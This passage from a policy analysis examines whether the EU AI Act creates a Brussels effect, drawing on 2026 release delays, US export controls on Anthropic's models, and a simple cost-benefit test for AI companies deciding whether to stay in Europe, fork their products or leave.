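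Companies can also stay in the EU without complying fully, an option missing from Bradford's choice between meeting the standard and giving up the market. When the model duties became enforceable in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for the required training summaries. It assessed 39 and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Some published summaries were very hard to find. A provider that expects slow enforcement may see little need to comply fully or leave.

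### In 2026 the main barrier was American

GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK between January and May 2026. But the companies released several models only to selected organisations, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, and the United States government then intervened.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported. The order did not require a general shutdown, but it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. In a notice reproduced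 by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* reports that OpenAI also postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

The Anthropic episode shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on whether it separates users by location or by nationality. An AI company can estimate where its users are, but it usually doesn't know their nationality. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so blocking foreigners meant blocking Americans too, whereas a block on Europe would have left Americans with access. This resembles Bradford's non-divisibility, except that the rule was American and its effect on users it didn't target was a loss of access.

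European authorities waited longer for the strongest models. In April Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic first gave access mainly to American partners, and Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model before any EU body, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Regnier responded that the AI Office would use its coming enforcement powers to obtain access if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

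Anthropic had agreed by 1 June to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its testing programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides then had to settle how ENISA would keep its access secure. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1.

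Access came five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, so the threat of using them may have helped. But Anthropic had offered access two months before those powers took effect. Nothing in this sequence suggests that Anthropic kept Mythos back to avoid EU rules. It was restricting access almost everywhere to a model with dangerous capabilities, and European institutions were among the later ones to get it.

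### Releases since August 2026

The main European delays since enforcement began have involved personal agents, which connect to users' email, calendars and shopping accounts and carry out tasks for them. OpenAI launched its agent, Dots, on 29 September. The launch on the personal Pro plan excluded the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, while business plans had wider access from the start, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. European consumers got access on 2 December, 64 days later. Payments through ChatGPT's Wallet remain limited to the United States, as Schock (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dots*.

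OpenAI has previously released agents in the EU later than elsewhere or with different default settings. In February 2025 it extended Operator, which controls a web browser, to the UK and several other countries but not to the EU, where users got access three weeks later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025). In June 2026 its coding agent Codex gained new features in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, with personalised memory off by default there, according to Fla's *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland*.

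The AI Act is a poor explanation for the Dots delay, because OpenAI also excluded consumers in Britain and Switzerland, which have no such law. Data protection is a likelier reason, since the EU, Britain and Switzerland have broadly similar rules and an agent that reads its user's email handles a lot of personal data. Another possible reason is that OpenAI treats the three as one sales region. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, so the delay did not reflect a decision to keep OpenAI's strongest models out of Europe permanently.

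Meta's rival agent, Muse, had still not reached European consumers in early December, and neither had Anthropic's Claude Duet, which remained a research preview. Meta launched Muse on 8 September only in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so it is difficult to blame EU rules for its absence so far. A launch across Asia and Latin America that skipped the EU would be stronger evidence that Meta was withholding Muse from the EU.

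## When does it pay an AI company to stay, split its product or leave?

Whether AI companies keep releasing their models in Europe under the AI Act depends largely on how much they earn there and how much compliance costs them. It also depends on how cheaply they can offer a separate version for Europe.

### How much would the market shrink?

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was the first sustained attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI. They wrote it before ChatGPT existed, when the Act was still a proposal. They ask how much the market shrinks when a rule makes AI products more expensive or less useful, and break the answer into four parts.

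One factor is whether buyers prefer products that comply with the Act. A company that buys a hiring tool may never find out whether the tool discriminates, even after years of use. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers compete on price, and careful sellers may drop out. A rule that guarantees some minimum quality could therefore increase demand. The European Commission relied on this argument when it proposed the Act.

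Another factor is whether buyers can leave the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung agree with Bradford that consumers are unlikely to move, but businesses are more mobile. A manufacturer could build its next factory outside the EU to avoid the rules on machinery and on software that manages workers, though Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that many would move an existing factory.

The decision also depends on what buyers could use instead. Every AI product sold in the EU has to meet the same rules, so a European buyer's alternative to a compliant product is ordinary software or human labour, which become poorer substitutes as AI improves. Outside the EU, compliant products compete with non-compliant ones, so buyers there will be more sensitive to differences in price or quality.

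Companies and investors can respond to EU rules by putting their money and staff into other markets, or by launching elsewhere first and taking on the cost of European compliance later. Small companies are more likely to do this than large ones with legal departments.

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that European buyers would stay, but that suppliers might delay products in the EU or avoid introducing them there. GovAI's count supports the forecast of delays, but data protection law seems to have caused most of them. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected that companies could identify European users at little cost through a good-faith check of their internet address or app store, and companies now rely on such checks. The boldest forecast was that makers of high-risk products such as medical devices would follow the EU's AI rules worldwide. It remains untested because the 2026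 amendments postponed those rules.

### A yearly test

A rough calculation shows which companies have reason to leave. Let every term be a share of the company's worldwide turnover. Staying in the EU for another year pays if

$$s\,m - c - 0.03\,p > 0,$$

where *s* is sales in the EU, *m* the profit margin on them, *c* the yearly cost of compliance and *p* the chance of receiving the maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover for a large model provider. The margin should count only costs that the company would save by leaving, such as computing power and customer support for Europeans. It has to train the model for its other customers anyway, so even a company that loses money overall can have a healthy *m* in Europe.

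Take an invented AI company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU at a margin of 50%, spends 0.5% of turnover on compliance and faces a 10% chance of the maximum fine:

$$0.20 \times 0.50 - 0.005 - 0.03 \times 0.10 = +0.092.$$

The company stays, by a wide margin. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine every year, the result would still be positive, at +0.065.

Now take an invented feature in a diversified group, such as an AI assistant inside a social network. Its European profit is only 0.1% of the group's turnover and compliance costs 0.05%, but the fine, if regulators calculate it on the turnover of the whole group, is as large as before:

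$$0.001 - 0.0005 - 0.03 \times 0.10 = -0.0025.$$

The group withholds the feature and would launch it only if it estimated the chance of the maximum fine at below about 1.7%. Both cases face the same fine, so they differ mainly in how much European profit depends on the decision. A group may therefore hold back a feature without ever considering leaving Europe.

Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform reports in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) that Europe accounted for 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's. Both figures include countries outside the EU, and the revenue comes mostly from advertisements and devices, so they are only a loose guide to *s* for an AI company. Meyers adds that other large American technology companies do not report European revenue separately. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world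 AI market at 15% or more, after comparing estimates based on AI spending, software sales and GDP. For *m*, they cite venture capitalists who estimated average margins of 50 to 60% in AI.

Compliance cost is harder to estimate. The Commission estimated that the original proposal would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Neither figure includes the duties for general-purpose models, which were added later. Much of the cost is fixed, which favours large companies. The same study estimated that maintaining a quality management system would cost €71,400 a year, which is negligible for Google but 3.6% of turnover for a start-up with sales of €2 million.

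### Small developers and free models

If a model provider's turnover is below €500 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. The 0.03 in the test then becomes 15 divided by turnover in millions of euros. If the invented AI company had a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine would be 30% of it, and the result would fall from +0.092 to +0.065. At €10 million, the result would be −0.055, and the company would leave. But a regulator is unlikely to fine a company more than its annual turnover, so *p* should be much lower for a very small developer.

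A free open-weight model has no sales, so *s·m* is zero and the test always comes out negative. Releasing it in the EU pays only if an indirect benefit *b* exceeds the compliance cost plus the expected fine. European users might provide that benefit through paid hosting, bug reports or a larger pool of engineers who know the developer's software. The Act's exemptions for open-source developers lower the compliance cost, but a developer can exclude Europe with a paragraph in the licence and lose no sales. This may help explain why Meta withheld multimodal Llama models in Europe but kept its social networks running there, with more than a fifth of its revenue at stake.

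### What a single year leaves out

The test leaves out reputation, which can favor either staying or leaving. A company that withdraws looks unreliable to business customers everywhere, but one that launches a product and then has to recall it looks worse. The test also leaves out competitors. Customers who switch to a rival while the company is away may not come back, so a year away can cost more than a year's profit.

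It also doesn't allow for launching later, which is often the best choice. Suppose the diversified group waits two months for regulators to explain how they read the law, and the chance of the maximum fine drops from 10% to 1%. The delay costs the group about 0.00017 of turnover in lost profit but reduces the expected fine by 0.0027. The feature then earns +0.0002 a year, so the group launches it. Much of the European record consists of short delays followed by a release, as one would expect if companies find the rules unclear but the market worth having.

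The test also assumes that a company cannot sell elsewhere what it no longer sells in Europe. Meyers argues that this is generally true of digital services. An exporter of goods can ship them to another country, but an online service can already take on users everywhere at almost no extra cost, so it cannot make up lost European revenue elsewhere. This would give AI companies more reason than carmakers to stay in Europe. The argument is weaker for AI than for social networks because every answer from a large model uses computing power. A company that is short of chips can use the computing power freed by leaving Europe to serve customers elsewhere, which makes withdrawal less costly.

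### One version or two

A company that stays must decide whether to offer its European version to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits from the two choices. In simplified form, one global version pays if

$$K > L + v,$$

where *K* is the cost of maintaining two versions, *L* the revenue lost outside Europe because customers there like the European version less, and *v* the running cost of applying EU rules to those customers.

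*K* depends mainly on how early in development the two versions have to separate, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A developer chooses data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model for particular uses, and then adds filters and an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the company has to train a second model and repeat nearly all the later work. If a filter or an on-screen notice is enough, the company can switch it on for European users alone. Tesla did something similar when it limited its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

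The AI Act's duties fall at different points in this process:

| Duty | Where it falls | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting copyright opt-outs | Training data | Only by training a second model |
| Reducing systemic risks | The model, or filters around it | Filters yes; retraining only with two models |
| Keeping the model secure | The company's own systems | Hardly: a stolen copy works anywhere |
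| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | The product | Yes, by user location |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | The product and the staff who run it | Yes, and doing so saves wages |
| Training summary, documentation, EU representative | Paperwork | Yes, with no change to the product |

The duties at the top of the table are the most likely to change what people outside Europe get, though lawyers dispute whether the copyright duty applies to training done outside the EU. Paperwork can have a weaker effect outside Europe, since anyone can read a published training summary.

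A company could in principle limit its risk testing to the version it sells in Europe. But if it finds a dangerous fault there and the same model runs in the United States, an American court may ask why it did nothing about the fault at home. Siegmann and Anderljung think this could push companies to fix such faults everywhere. But they also say some companies may instead separate their products so that findings about one do not apply to the other.

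Non-divisibility spreads EU rules through the Brussels effect when companies stay in Europe, but it also makes staying more expensive. A company can avoid the cost of two versions by leaving Europe instead. If it stays and sells only the European version, it has to weigh the profit it loses in the rest of the world against the profit it makes in Europe. The invented AI company earns 40% of turnover as profit outside the EU, at the same margin, and gains 9.2% of turnover by staying. It would therefore leave if a single global version cost it more than about 23% of its profit outside the EU. Few of the Act's present duties seem likely to reduce that profit so much.

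### Will EU rules for AI spread?

Two months before Siegmann and Anderljung's report, Alex Engler had predicted a more limited Brussels effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He argues that the effect depends on how a business is organised. LinkedIn recommends jobs and candidates across one worldwide network, so it can't easily run a separate algorithm for Europe. A firm that builds hiring software for employers already makes different models for different jobs, languages and countries. Because code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt, Engler writes, such a firm can follow the Act for its European models and ignore it for the rest.

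This is largely compatible with Siegmann and Anderljung's view. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Policy Debate* (2022), an online discussion with Engler, Anderljung wondered whether the two of them differed only in how they summarised their views. But they differ on chatbot notices. Engler expects most websites to show the notices to everyone, since adding one is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that hiding one from non-Europeans is also trivial, and expect the practice to spread only if people elsewhere come to see disclosure as a sign of honesty. Their reasoning fits the theory better, since the theory predicts little when *K* is close to zero.

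Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also expect a limited Brussels effect, but see both benefits and drawbacks in it. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which is better suited to risks that engineers can measure than to harm to fundamental rights or democracy. Companies and governments that copy the Act would copy this weakness too. Almada and Radu also point out that a provider can escape strict rules without leaving Europe by declaring that its system does not pose a high risk, which no authority has to confirm in advance. Providers of general-purpose models have much less room to do this, because computing thresholds and Commission decisions determine which models carry the heaviest duties.

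The strongest case that Europe still has influence comes from trade figures. Meyers argues that an exporter cares about how much a market imports, not how fast its economy grows, and Europe takes about 30% of the world's imports of services. He notes that technology companies that threatened to leave have tended to back down. But he also gives examples of companies that stayed and complied only in Europe. Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Meta offered paid subscriptions as an alternative to targeted advertising. Customers elsewhere had little to gain from these changes, so *L* was large. Meyers's evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that companies will stay than for the claim that they will apply EU rules elsewhere.

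Later sceptics put more weight on governments. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model a contest in which companies can comply, evade or withdraw, and governments respond. They predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because too much is at stake in AI for other countries to let the EU write their rules. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many states want their own models, trained on their languages. Anda Bologa of CEPA found few countries copying the Act. Among the larger economies, Canada and Brazil were the closest to doing so, but both were still undecided when she wrote. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects the EU and other regulators to learn from one another as participants in a shared process.

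Most of this concerns the de jure effect, and Bologa concedes that a few technology giants may still find it cheaper to build a single product to EU specifications. Foreign governments could prevent that only by passing rules that conflict with the EU's, the outcome Lancieri and colleagues fear.

In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford wrote optimistically that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". As Crum observes, she finished the book before the EU adopted the final Act and does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model in it. Her forecast therefore has little bearing on the duties that now matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic.

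### Who depends on whom

Bradford's theory assumes that companies need Europe more than Europe needs any one company. AI could reverse this. Almada and Radu note that only a few companies can afford to build the largest models and that most other AI firms build on top of them. Most of the companies building the largest models are foreign. If European banks, hospitals and ministries come to rely on three or four American models, a threat to withdraw one might persuade the EU to soften its rules.

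But dependence also makes the threat more expensive to carry out, because customers who cannot do without a model will pay more for it. On the invented figures above, the AI company would give up 9.2% of turnover for every year it stayed away. If the EU then abolished every rule and fine, the company would save 0.8% of turnover a year, and would need more than eleven years to recover the cost of one year's absence. The diversified group can threaten to withhold its new feature much more credibly, since it loses nothing by doing so, but Europeans would hardly suffer without the feature.

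Competition further weakens the threat to leave. Crum doubts that a few giants must dominate AI as they do much of the internet, and mentions the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. France's Mistral offers a European alternative. If one American provider left, the others would gain its customers, so each has a reason to stay if its rivals leave. Open-weight models also give buyers some protection, because a developer can't switch off a copy that already runs on a European company's servers.

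These alternatives have limits. Chinese providers must meet the same EU duties, and some buyers will not trust them with sensitive data. A weaker model may be good enough to summarise documents but not to find flaws in a bank's software. Competition also does not protect buyers when a government bars its companies from serving foreigners, as the US government briefly did with Anthropic.

The 2026 amendments suggest that American model providers have not had decisive leverage over the EU so far. Before the EU adopted the amendments, Crum reported pressure for a pause from the American government and from European companies and politicians. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which burden many European businesses, but kept the duties of model providers. If dependence on American models had given their providers decisive leverage, the EU would probably have relaxed those duties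 first.
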